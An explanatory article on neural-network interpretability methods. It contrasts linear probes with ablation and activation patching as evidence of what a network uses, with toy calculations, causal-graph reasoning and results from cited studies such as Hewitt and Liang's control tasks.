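# Ablation and linear probes as evidence of what a neural network uses

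## What do a linear probe and an ablation measure?

Linear probes and ablations are two methods used in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a network's internal values to see whether those values predict some property of the input, such as the species of an animal in a photograph or the tense of a sentence. In an ablation, researchers remove some of the internal values while the network runs and record how the output changes. Researchers often apply both methods to the same network, but the methods measure different things, so their results may disagree.

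### A network with four units

A simple network might sort photographs of animals into dogs and everything else. The pixels feed three units, which feed a fourth that produces the output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes on a single number, its activation. In many networks, a middle unit passes on zero when the sum is negative. Units at the same stage form a layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples.

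For one photograph of a dog, the three middle units might have activations of 10, 5 and 2. The list h = (10, 5, 2) is a point in "activation space", which has one axis per unit. Let the output unit compute the score 2h₁ − h₂ + 0h₃, where a positive score means "dog". This photograph scores 15.

Real networks are much larger. AlexNet, a well-known image network from 2012, has eight layers and 60 million parameters, according to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018). It is a convolutional network, in which a small detector sweeps across the whole picture and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) counts each feature map as one unit.

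A network doesn't have to store each concept in its own unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, points out that single neurons often respond to several kinds of features, so researchers also study directions. A direction is a weighted combination of units, treated as one axis in activation space. An example is ŵ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), where the hat marks a vector of length 1 (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). The photograph's position along that axis is the dot product h·ŵ = 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 + 0 × 2 = 10. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

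### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the probe for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Language researchers had already arrived at much the same idea. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which fitted classifiers to word embeddings, fixed lists of numbers that represent words.

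The experimenter runs the trained network on labelled inputs, records the activations h at one layer, and fits a classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from h. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes w·h + b, where w holds one weight per unit and b is a constant, and a result above zero counts as yes. With more than two classes, the probe computes one such sum per class, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities. Fitting changes only w and b and does not affect the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers.

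Suppose a probe for "the animal is sitting" has w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = −12. The photograph above gives 10 − 12 = −2, so the probe classifies the animal as not sitting. Dividing w by its length (here already 1) gives a direction ŵ in activation space, which the probe assigns to the concept.

Probe accuracy is the share of labelled inputs, not used in training the probe, that it classifies correctly. It measures how well a flat boundary in activation space separates the classes, so it is better evidence of the information's format than of its amount. No layer can contain more information about a photograph than its pixels do, yet probes are usually more accurate at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, Alain and Bengio's probes were wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% of the time after the last. Some of that fall may come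 from the probes having more numbers as input, since the last block has eight times as many feature maps as the first. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks of equal width, so the network does seem to rearrange the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between format and amount with a photograph of a lion beside the same kind of data printed as computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

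A failed linear probe therefore does not show that the information is missing, since a layer may hold it in a form that no flat boundary can separate. The reason for accepting this limit comes from neuroscience. A single neuron can compute a weighted sum, so success with a linear decoder indicates that a neuron further along could read the information out directly, as *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains. The output unit in the toy network computes this kind of sum.

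High probe accuracy can also be misleading. If nine photographs in ten show a standing animal, a probe that always answers "not sitting" is 90% accurate, so the figure means little without a baseline. High accuracy also doesn't show that training put the information there. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio's probe error dropped from 8% to 2% as the images passed through layers of random weights. A probe with very many inputs can also memorise its training labels, so for one large network, where some layers had hundreds of thousands of values, they gave each probe a random 1,000.

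### Class selectivity

A cruder measurement looks at one unit at a time and needs no classifier. Class selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the others. Morcos and colleagues borrowed an index from neuroscience for it:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's highest average activation on any class, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other classes. The index ranges from 0, for a unit with the same average on every class, to 1, for a unit active on only one class.

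Suppose unit 1 averages 8 on dogs, 3 on cats and 1 on birds. Its highest class mean is 8 and the mean of the others is 2, so its selectivity is (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. Unit 2 averages 3 on dogs, 6 on cats and 5 on birds. Its highest class mean is 6, for cats, and the mean of the others is 4, so its selectivity is (6 − 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.2.

The index is a ratio, so it would still be 0.6 for unit 1 if every activation were a hundred times smaller. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a difference, the average activation on a chosen class minus the average on the rest, and measures the overall size of a unit's activation separately. For dogs, the difference is 6 for unit 1 and −2.5 for unit 2. The minus sign matters because a unit that is less active for dogs also helps a probe tell dogs apart. The two definitions can rank the same units differently, so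 a comparison between studies has to allow for that.

### Ablation

To ablate a unit in a neural network, an experimenter overwrites its activation with a value that does not depend on the current input, then lets the later layers compute as usual. This removes the unit's contribution while the network runs, without changing the weights. It takes a line or two of code, whereas silencing individual neurons in living tissue is technically hard.

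There are several candidates for the replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the common ones:

- Zero ablation puts 0 in place of the activation.
- Mean ablation puts in the unit's average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation puts in the activation that the unit had on some other input, drawn at random.

In the toy network, unit 1 has an activation of 10 on the dog photograph. Its mean activation is 4 over a dataset with equal numbers of dogs, cats and birds, and its activation on a randomly drawn cat photograph might be 1.

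| Ablation of unit 1 | Value used | Score (2h₁ − h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | dog |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | not a dog |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | dog |
| Resample (one draw) | 1 | −3 | not a dog |

The score falls whichever replacement value is used, but the final answer depends on that value. Neither zero nor the mean is always more harmful. Morcos and colleagues found the mean more harmful in their image networks and therefore used zero, while the experiments in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) suggested that zero was more harmful.

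Experimenters also ablate groups of units, partly because removing one unit from a large network often has little or no effect. Morcos and colleagues removed more and more units in random order and plotted accuracy against the number removed. Hayne and colleagues divided each layer into sixteen groups of equal size, by selectivity and by strength of activation, and set one group at a time to zero.

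Whatever is ablated, the result is the ablated network's performance minus the intact network's, on a measure the experimenter picks. The measure may be accuracy, the loss (the error score that training minimises), or how far the correct class drops in the network's ranking.

Directional ablation removes a direction instead of a unit. It subtracts from the activations their component along a unit vector ŵ and leaves everything at right angles to it alone:

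h' = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Two dimensions are enough to show how this works, so we keep only the first two units, with h = (10, 5) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8).

1. The position along ŵ is h·ŵ = 6 + 4 = 10.
2. The component along ŵ is 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8).
3. Subtraction leaves h' = (10, 5) − (6, 8) = (4, −3).
4. The new position along ŵ is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0.

A second photograph has h = (13, 9). Its position along ŵ is 15, so its component is (9, 12), and subtracting that again leaves (4, −3). The two photographs' activations differed only along ŵ, so after the ablation the later layers receive the same vector for both. The "sitting" probe, which gave −2 for the first and +3 for the second, now gives −12 for both.

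The ablation changes the network's scores for the two photographs from 15 and 17 to 11, but the network still classifies both as dogs. Whether the ablation had an effect therefore depends on whether we measure the score or the final answer. Another problem with the example is that the second unit is now set to −3, a value it could never output if it outputs zero for every negative sum.

### Residual streams and SAE features

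Most recent work of this kind studies language models, which are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each token position it maintains a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made the residual stream central to their account of how transformers compute.

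This design complicates ablation, because a later layer can write back what the experimenter removed. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, therefore applies the subtraction at every layer and every token position. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does the same across all 80 layers of a model and adds a second run that removes a random direction for comparison. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 out of 50 completions in one half of the test and 44 out of 50 in the other, so counting changed completions alone would have made that direction look important. But the behaviour under study persisted in that run, whereas removing the direction fitted to the behaviour suppressed most cases of it.

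Ablating a single direction can have a large effect. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ablating one sentiment direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. A model that started at 90% accuracy, with chance at 50%, would fall to just under 60%.

Researchers can also get directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that they train to rewrite a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called an SAE feature. The dictionary can hold more directions than the layer has units, and researchers don't have to name the concepts in advance. However, the rebuilt activations are only approximate, and many features don't match any concept that a person would pick.

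### From reading to use

Suppose that the activation of unit 3 in the toy network rises with the amount of grass in the photograph. A probe with all its weight on unit 3 could then separate grassy photographs from the rest without a mistake. Ablating unit 3 would not change any score, because the output unit multiplies its activation by zero.

This is visible in the weights of a four-unit network, but not in those of a network with 60 million parameters. Some early users of probes still took a probe's success as a sign that the network used the information. Belinkov cites a 2018 study by Hupkes and colleagues in which a linear probe was supposed to reveal features that the network relied on. He objects that the network and the probe learn separately, and that the network's original task plays no part in fitting the probe. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024)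 makes a similar point, that decoded information may be unnecessary for the task unless a causal manipulation shows otherwise. Ablation is such a manipulation because it changes the network's computation.

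## Why is ablation treated as evidence that a network uses something?

Ablation can distinguish between explanations that fit the same correlation. Suppose one unit in an image network has an activation of 10 on every photograph of a dog and 0 on every other photograph, while the network's "dog" score is 15 on dogs and −5 on everything else. A probe on that unit would be perfectly accurate, but several wirings would produce the same activations and scores.

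### Three causal graphs

Let U be the unit, Y the dog score, and E and F two signals in an earlier layer, both equal to 10 on dogs and 0 otherwise. An arrow from one value to another means that the first is an input in computing the second.

- **The unit drives the output.** U copies E, and the network computes the score as 2U − 5.
- **The unit and the output share a source.** U copies E, but the later layers read E directly and compute 2E − 5.
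- **The unit leads nowhere.** E responds to leashes and F to floppy ears. U copies E, while the score is 2F − 5. Leashes and floppy ears appear in the same photographs, so U rises and falls with the score without contributing to it.

The table gives the score for a photograph of a dog.

| Wiring | Graph | Intact | U set to 0 | E set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit drives the output | E → U → Y | 15 | −5 | −5 |
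| Shared source | U ← E → Y | 15 | 15 | −5 |
| Unit leads nowhere | E → U, F → Y | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Ablating U changes the score only in the first wiring. Telling the other two apart requires a second ablation, of E. Real networks often combine the wirings. In a transformer, for example, a signal in the residual stream can reach the output both through a given unit and around it, and ablating the unit blocks only the route through it.

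*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, that layer may be producing the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. More labelled examples would not show which explanation is correct, because both produce the same correlation.

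### The interventionist account of causation

Treating ablation as evidence of use follows interventionism, the view that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses, is a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure lowers the reading and also brings storms, so a low reading predicts storms. But moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

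The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y given that we observe X at the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. For the barometer,

P(storm | reading = low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm).

Pearl represents a causal system as a set of equations, one for each variable. The do-operator replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the system's causal graph, this removes every arrow into X.

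An ablation performs this operation almost literally. In the first wiring above, setting the unit to zero replaces the equation U = E with U = 0 and leaves Y = 2U − 5 unchanged. A neural network consists of such equations, and the experimenter knows all of them, which is rarely true of a natural system. Interpretability researchers can therefore treat the network as the causal graph. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains that they treat each component as a mediator, a step through which the input affects the output.

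The philosopher James Woodward set out in more detail what "the right way" requires. A change counts as an intervention on X, for the purpose of testing whether X causes Y, if it meets four conditions:

1. It alone determines the value of X.
2. It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. It is not itself the result of something that affects Y by such a route.
4. It leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those that lie on the path through X.

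A drug trial without a placebo can violate the second condition, since patients may recover because they expect the treatment to work.

Overwriting an activation with a constant meets all four conditions if X is the activation itself. However, researchers usually want to know about the information the activation carries, and overwriting it also changes other things, such as the overall size of the vector that the next layer receives. If the output gets worse because that size is unusual, the experiment has the same flaw as the drug trial.

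A probe involves no intervention. Joshi and colleagues place probing and ablation on Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions, where the lowest rung concerns associations, the next concerns the effects of interventions, and the highest concerns what would have happened in a particular case. Probes give evidence on the first rung and ablations on the second, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

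Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion from theories of representation. On the mainstream theories, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and can misrepresent the feature. A standard probe tests only the first condition. Millière and Buckner compare probing to recovering a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. The pond doesn't represent the word, even if someone can decode it from the ripples.

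### The lesion tradition

Ablation came to artificial networks from neuroscience. In a lesion study, researchers examine an animal or patient with damage to one brain region. If an ability is missing, they infer that the region helps produce it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents ablation in neural networks as the same kind of experiment.

According to Millière and Buckner, early researchers mostly disabled random units in artificial networks to demonstrate "graceful degradation", the tendency of performance to decline gradually as damage accumulates, much as it does in brains. Later researchers disabled particular units to find out what those units did.

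Ablation is easier in an artificial network than in living tissue, though Barrett and colleagues suggest that techniques for controlling neurons with light may eventually make single neurons in brains easier to silence. In an artificial network, the experimenter can also record the effect on every other unit, restore the network and repeat the test on any input. These advantages help explain ablation's high reputation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, mentions a proposal to treat ablation as the "gold standard" of interpretability evidence, and adds that a drop in performance after ablation seems a reasonable definition of importance.

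In networks, as in brains, damage in one place can disturb several functions, because single neurons often serve more than one. Directional ablation is partly a response to this problem.

### Necessity and sufficiency

"The network uses this component" can mean that the component is necessary for a behaviour or that it is sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Ablation tests necessity. The usual test of sufficiency is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another.

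Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". To find out which components are sufficient for the answer "Rome", an experimenter would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the "clean" prompt) and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Louvre prompt (the "corrupted" prompt), but overwrite one activation with the saved value.
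3. Check how far the model's scores have moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

If copying one activation brings back "Rome", that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour in this context. Researchers call this direction "denoising". In the reverse, "noising", they copy an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and check whether "Rome" disappears. Noising tests whether the activation was necessary, and is a resample ablation with a carefully chosen replacement.

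Choosing which prompt supplies the replacement activation makes noising more specific than zero or mean ablation. An activation in the Colosseum run may carry the information that the text is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing the activation removes all three. Replacing it with one from the Louvre prompt changes only the landmark, while using one from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would change only the language. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend patching over ablation in most situations. However, patching reveals only components that treat the two prompts differently, so it would miss a component that detects that the answer should be a place.

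A component can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa. Suppose component C receives signals from A and B, both of which are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. C may require both signals (an AND gate), so that each is necessary but not sufficient, or either one (an OR gate), so that each is sufficient but not necessary.

| C turns on if | Clean run, A switched off | Corrupted run, A switched on | A is |
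|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B are on | C turns off | C stays off | necessary, not sufficient |
| A OR B is on | C stays on | C turns on | sufficient, not necessary |

An ablation of A alone would miss its role in the OR gate, and a sufficiency test of A alone would miss its role in the AND gate. Automated searches have the same problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a search that restores components one at a time and discards any whose restoration has no effect. With an AND gate, the search discards whichever input it restores first. That input is still in place when the search restores the second, so it attributes the whole effect to the second.

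Copying a late component's activation from the clean prompt can restore the answer without showing that the component is sufficient by itself. That activation already contains the results of the earlier layers' computation, and the earlier components may have been essential for producing the answer.

Tests of sufficiency vary in strictness. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on protein sequences, set every component outside a proposed circuit to zero and checked whether the circuit could still produce the behaviour. This test is closer to the definition of sufficiency, but it disrupts the network much more than steering, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activations and checks whether the behaviour appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats steering as evidence of sufficiency "in a context" and ablation as evidence of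 necessity "on a distribution", meaning over the kind of inputs the experimenter tried.

Researchers sometimes call a component "the mechanism" for a behaviour after a patch succeeds. Joshi and colleagues object that other routes may also be sufficient, so a successful patch doesn't show that the component is necessary or unique. They also treat necessity as a claim about what the network would have done on a specific input, not about an average over many inputs. This is a high standard, but for a single activation it seems easier to meet than it sounds, because the experimenter can run the same input with and without the ablation. An average drop in accuracy, however, doesn't show that the component was necessary in every case.

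### Why an effect needs a random control

If an ablation lowers a network's accuracy, the network may have needed the removed information, or any change of that size at that point might have disrupted the later layers. The drop alone doesn't favour either explanation. A random control, which makes an arbitrary change of the same size at the same point, distinguishes them because only the first explanation predicts that the real ablation will do more damage.

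The control has to change the activations by as much as the ablation being tested. A randomly chosen direction in a layer of 4,096 units captures, on average, 1/4,096 of the squared length of an activation vector. Removing it may barely disturb the network, and then almost any fitted direction would look important by comparison.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses a control that avoids this problem. Kousar and Zia studied image networks made of successive blocks and replaced the output of one block at a time with its average. For the control, they shuffled the resulting changes in activations among the units. Suppose an ablation in the toy network with the score 2h₁ − h₂ changes the three middle activations by −6, −1 and 0, which lowers the score by 11. One shuffled version would change them by −1, 0 and −6. The total size of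 the change is the same, but the score falls by only 2. The average fall over all six possible orders is about 2.3, so most of the damage in this example depends on which units changed.

In the smallest MambaVision network, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the control with shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly as much. Averaged over blocks, the difference had a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 points. Without the control, those drops would have looked like a measure of what each block contributed. The control did reveal a difference in DeiT-Small, a more conventional vision transformer, where ablating a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled changes did. Part of the contrast arises because ablating a single MambaVision block does so little damage. Relative to total damage, the effect of content on accuracy was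 about as large in MambaVision as in Swin-T, another transformer in the study.

### Why the outcome measure matters

An ablation shows that a component matters for whatever the experimenter measured. Suppose that an image network sorts equal numbers of photographs into 1,000 classes, and one unit is essential for recognizing beagles and irrelevant to everything else. Ablating it could reduce accuracy on beagles from 100% to zero, but overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, so the unit would look unimportant to an experimenter who measured only overall accuracy. The choice of measure has mattered in practice. Barrett and colleagues report a weak relation between a unit's class selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy on any class when the unit is ablated, but little relation between selectivity and the drop in overall accuracy.

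Accuracy can also miss changes that don't alter the answer, as when mean ablation reduced the toy network's score from 15 to 3 but the output remained "dog". Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the score for the correct answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one, before the network turns its scores into probabilities. It captures partial effects and is unaffected by changes that raise both scores equally. Probabilities are less reliable for comparing components, because adding 2 to a score may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But when a corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, a patch that merely damages the model can improve the logit difference, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures.

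Kousar and Zia's results also depended on the measure. The real and shuffled changes had nearly the same effect on accuracy and on the rank of the correct class, but slightly different effects on the probability the network gave that class. Kousar and Zia interpret these differences as changes in confidence, since the order of the classes hardly changed.

Some ablation experiments measure something other than the network's output. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) removed SAE features from a language model's activations and recorded how a probe's predictions changed. This shows which features the probe depends on, so the paper makes no causal claim about the words the model would go on to predict.

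### Claims that an experiment could refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field has relied too much on intuition and should make claims that an experiment could disprove. One of their main examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. An earlier study found that several saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. The maps looked convincing but could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

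They show how to improve a claim by rewriting one about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature, such as curves:

- **Very weak:** These neurons are the foundation of the network's function. "Foundation" is too vague for any result to contradict it.
- **Weak:** If selectivity is important, such neurons should exist. A search could fail to find them, but finding them would not show that they do anything.
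- **Average:** If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating these neurons should lower accuracy. This names a cause, an experiment and a result.
- **Strong:** Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on directions spread across neurons, ablating those directions should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

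The strong version is better because it makes a specific prediction and compares it with a rival one. Leavitt and Morcos also say that it separates necessity from sufficiency, but that claim is harder to accept because both experiments in this version remove something. Elsewhere they acknowledge that ablating single neurons cannot test sufficiency. Ablating them also cannot show whether a network needs to learn selective neurons, because the network was trained with those neurons present and might have learned another solution without them.

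Their general model for a good hypothesis is that "perturbing the representation in dimension X should change the output in dimension Y". Interpretability papers do not always limit their claims this way. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how you read verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use by convention without intending a causal claim.

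Like the very weak hypothesis, a probe-based claim such as "this layer represents whether the animal is sitting" is not refutable. "A probe can predict sitting from this layer with 95% accuracy" is refutable, but it is only about what can be decoded. A refutable claim about use has to predict what an intervention will do. For a network that writes captions, the claim might be that removing the probe's direction from this layer will lower accuracy on posture by at least 10 percentage points more than random changes of equal size, and will lower accuracy on colour by less than 1 point. The claim is false if the random changes do as much damage or if accuracy on colour falls just as far. If accuracy does not change, the direction was not necessary for the captions, although the network may have another copy of the information.

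## How can a linear probe succeed on information the network does not use?

Fitting a probe does not involve the network's later layers, so the probe can succeed whether or not those layers use the property. The information may have come in with the input, or the probe may have learned to infer the labels from something simpler. Even when the network does use the property, the probe's weights can point to the wrong units.

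### Information that came with the input

Training pushes a network to get its answers right, but it puts little pressure on the network to discard information that does no harm. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks keep information that their task does not require. Their networks performed natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For the verb's tense, the experiment went as follows:

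1. They took MultiNLI, a dataset of about 393,000 training pairs, and kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. This left 69,652 pairs, in which tense could not help with the task because it never varied.
2. They drew an equally large sample from the full dataset, in which tense did vary.
3. They trained the same kind of network on each set.
4. They froze both networks and trained probes to predict tense from the vectors that the networks produced for new sentences, some in the past tense and some in the present.

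They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. If networks encoded only the information their task required, the probes should have done worse on the networks trained on data in which the property never varied. The table gives probe accuracy, where chance is 50%, for one network, which reads each sentence in both directions and averages the results.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant |
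|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Ravichander and colleagues tried four network designs, and the gap was under three points in all of them. Their probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so they were not linear. But the words that indicated the property in the probes' test sentences did not appear in their training sentences, so the probes could not have succeeded by memorising words.

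Most of the information about tense seems to have come from the pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started from random embeddings, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same design. Even then, in networks trained on the smaller samples, accuracy was almost the same when tense was held constant (63.1%) as when it varied (63.8%). So the networks also picked up a little information about tense during training that they did not need.

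These results show that the task did not require tense, but they do not show that the networks ignored it. Training only on the past tense does not reward a network for using tense or for ignoring it, so the network's answers might change arbitrarily when it is given the present tense. The filter's tense labels also matched those of the probing dataset only 89% of the time.

A second experiment is more convincing because the irrelevant property varied in training. The task was to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings, so a network whose answers depended on *c* would have made more mistakes. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with fewer units, though these did the main task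 just as well, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

### A probe that learns the task itself

Many words almost always have the same part of speech. A probe that can recognize a word from the network's activations can therefore memorize that word's usual part of speech, such as noun for *dog*, and score well even if the network never computes part of speech.

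Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get in this way. The real task was to give every word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a tag at random and kept it the same in every sentence. *Dog* might always be a preposition, for example. These labels say nothing about grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

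probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its context. These are the results for its first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

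The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about whether ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe does much worse on random tags, which makes its result better evidence, but it still gets 71% of them right. Dropout, a common way to keep a classifier from memorising its training data, did not reliably help.

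Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Earlier studies had found that parts of speech were easier to decode from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe gave the same ranking, with 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). They suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher only because it is closer to the raw words, which makes individual words easier to recognize. The probe's results on an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors support this explanation. Its accuracy was 96.3%, almost the same as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

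A control task is useful only if it tests for the shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will make an activation patch succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

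*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to using random labels as a control. Its method, which probes a language model by prompting it, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, yet another of the paper's experiments suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that activations may contain the information needed to predict even random labels. This seems right, because the activations contain information about each word's identity. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on how clearly they show that identity as well as on how much the probe can memorise. One alternative is to measure how few bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, which penalises a probe that must memorise a lot of detail. *Information-Theoretic Probing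 with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that this measure, unlike selectivity, does not require careful tuning of the probe.

Neither measure tests whether the network uses the information. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for one task, parity (whether a count is odd or even), stayed at 50% accuracy while the real probes reached almost 100%. This gap rules out memorisation, but a probe for grass on the toy network's unused third unit would pass the same test.

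### Weights that point to the wrong units

It is tempting to look at a successful probe's largest weights and conclude that those units carry the property. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues showed why this fails, in a paper on decoding brain recordings. Their example has two measurements:

x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = noise

The best decoder is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and leaves the signal. It gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, although x₂ contains no signal.

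Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the activations of two units. The signal is 1 if the animal in a photograph is sitting and 0 if it is standing, and the noise is the brightness of the photograph.

| Photograph | Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting, dark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sitting, bright | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Standing, dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing, bright | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

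The average of x₂ is 2 for both postures, so x₂ alone does not indicate posture. A threshold on x₁ alone classifies at most three of the four photographs correctly, because differences in brightness obscure the effect of posture. A threshold on the difference x₁ − x₂ classifies all four correctly.

This matters for directional ablation because researchers often take the direction to remove from a probe. Here the probe's weights are (1, −1). Removing that direction changes the activations for the bright sitting animal from (5, 4) to (4.5, 4.5) and those for the dark one from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The activations for both standing animals stay the same. The second unit now averages 2.5 for sitting animals and 2 for standing ones, so the ablation has added information about posture to a unit that had none.

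Haufe and colleagues also gave a remedy for linear decoders, which is to convert the weights into a pattern that shows how the activations change with the signal. To do this, a researcher multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations and divides by the variance of the decoder's output:

- The variance is 0.25 for the signal and 4 for the noise, and the two are uncorrelated.
- The covariance matrix therefore has rows (4.25, 4) and (4, 4).
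- Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.25, 0).
- Dividing by 0.25 gives (1, 0).

The pattern correctly shows that the signal affects only the first unit. It does not show whether any later layer reads that unit.

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, use causal graphs to extend the argument to nonlinear decoders. They call a feature relevant to a decoder if leaving it out, while keeping all the others, raises the lowest error any decoder could achieve. In the graphs below, S is a stimulus, R is a response, X₁ and X₂ are measured features of brain activity, and H is an unmeasured variable.

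| Causal graph | Is X₂ relevant to decoding? | What X₂ actually is |
|---|---|---|
| S → X₁ ← X₂ | Yes, for S | Not an effect of S |
| S → X₁ → X₂ | No, for S | An effect of S |
| X₂ → X₁ ← H → R | Yes, for R | Not a cause of R |
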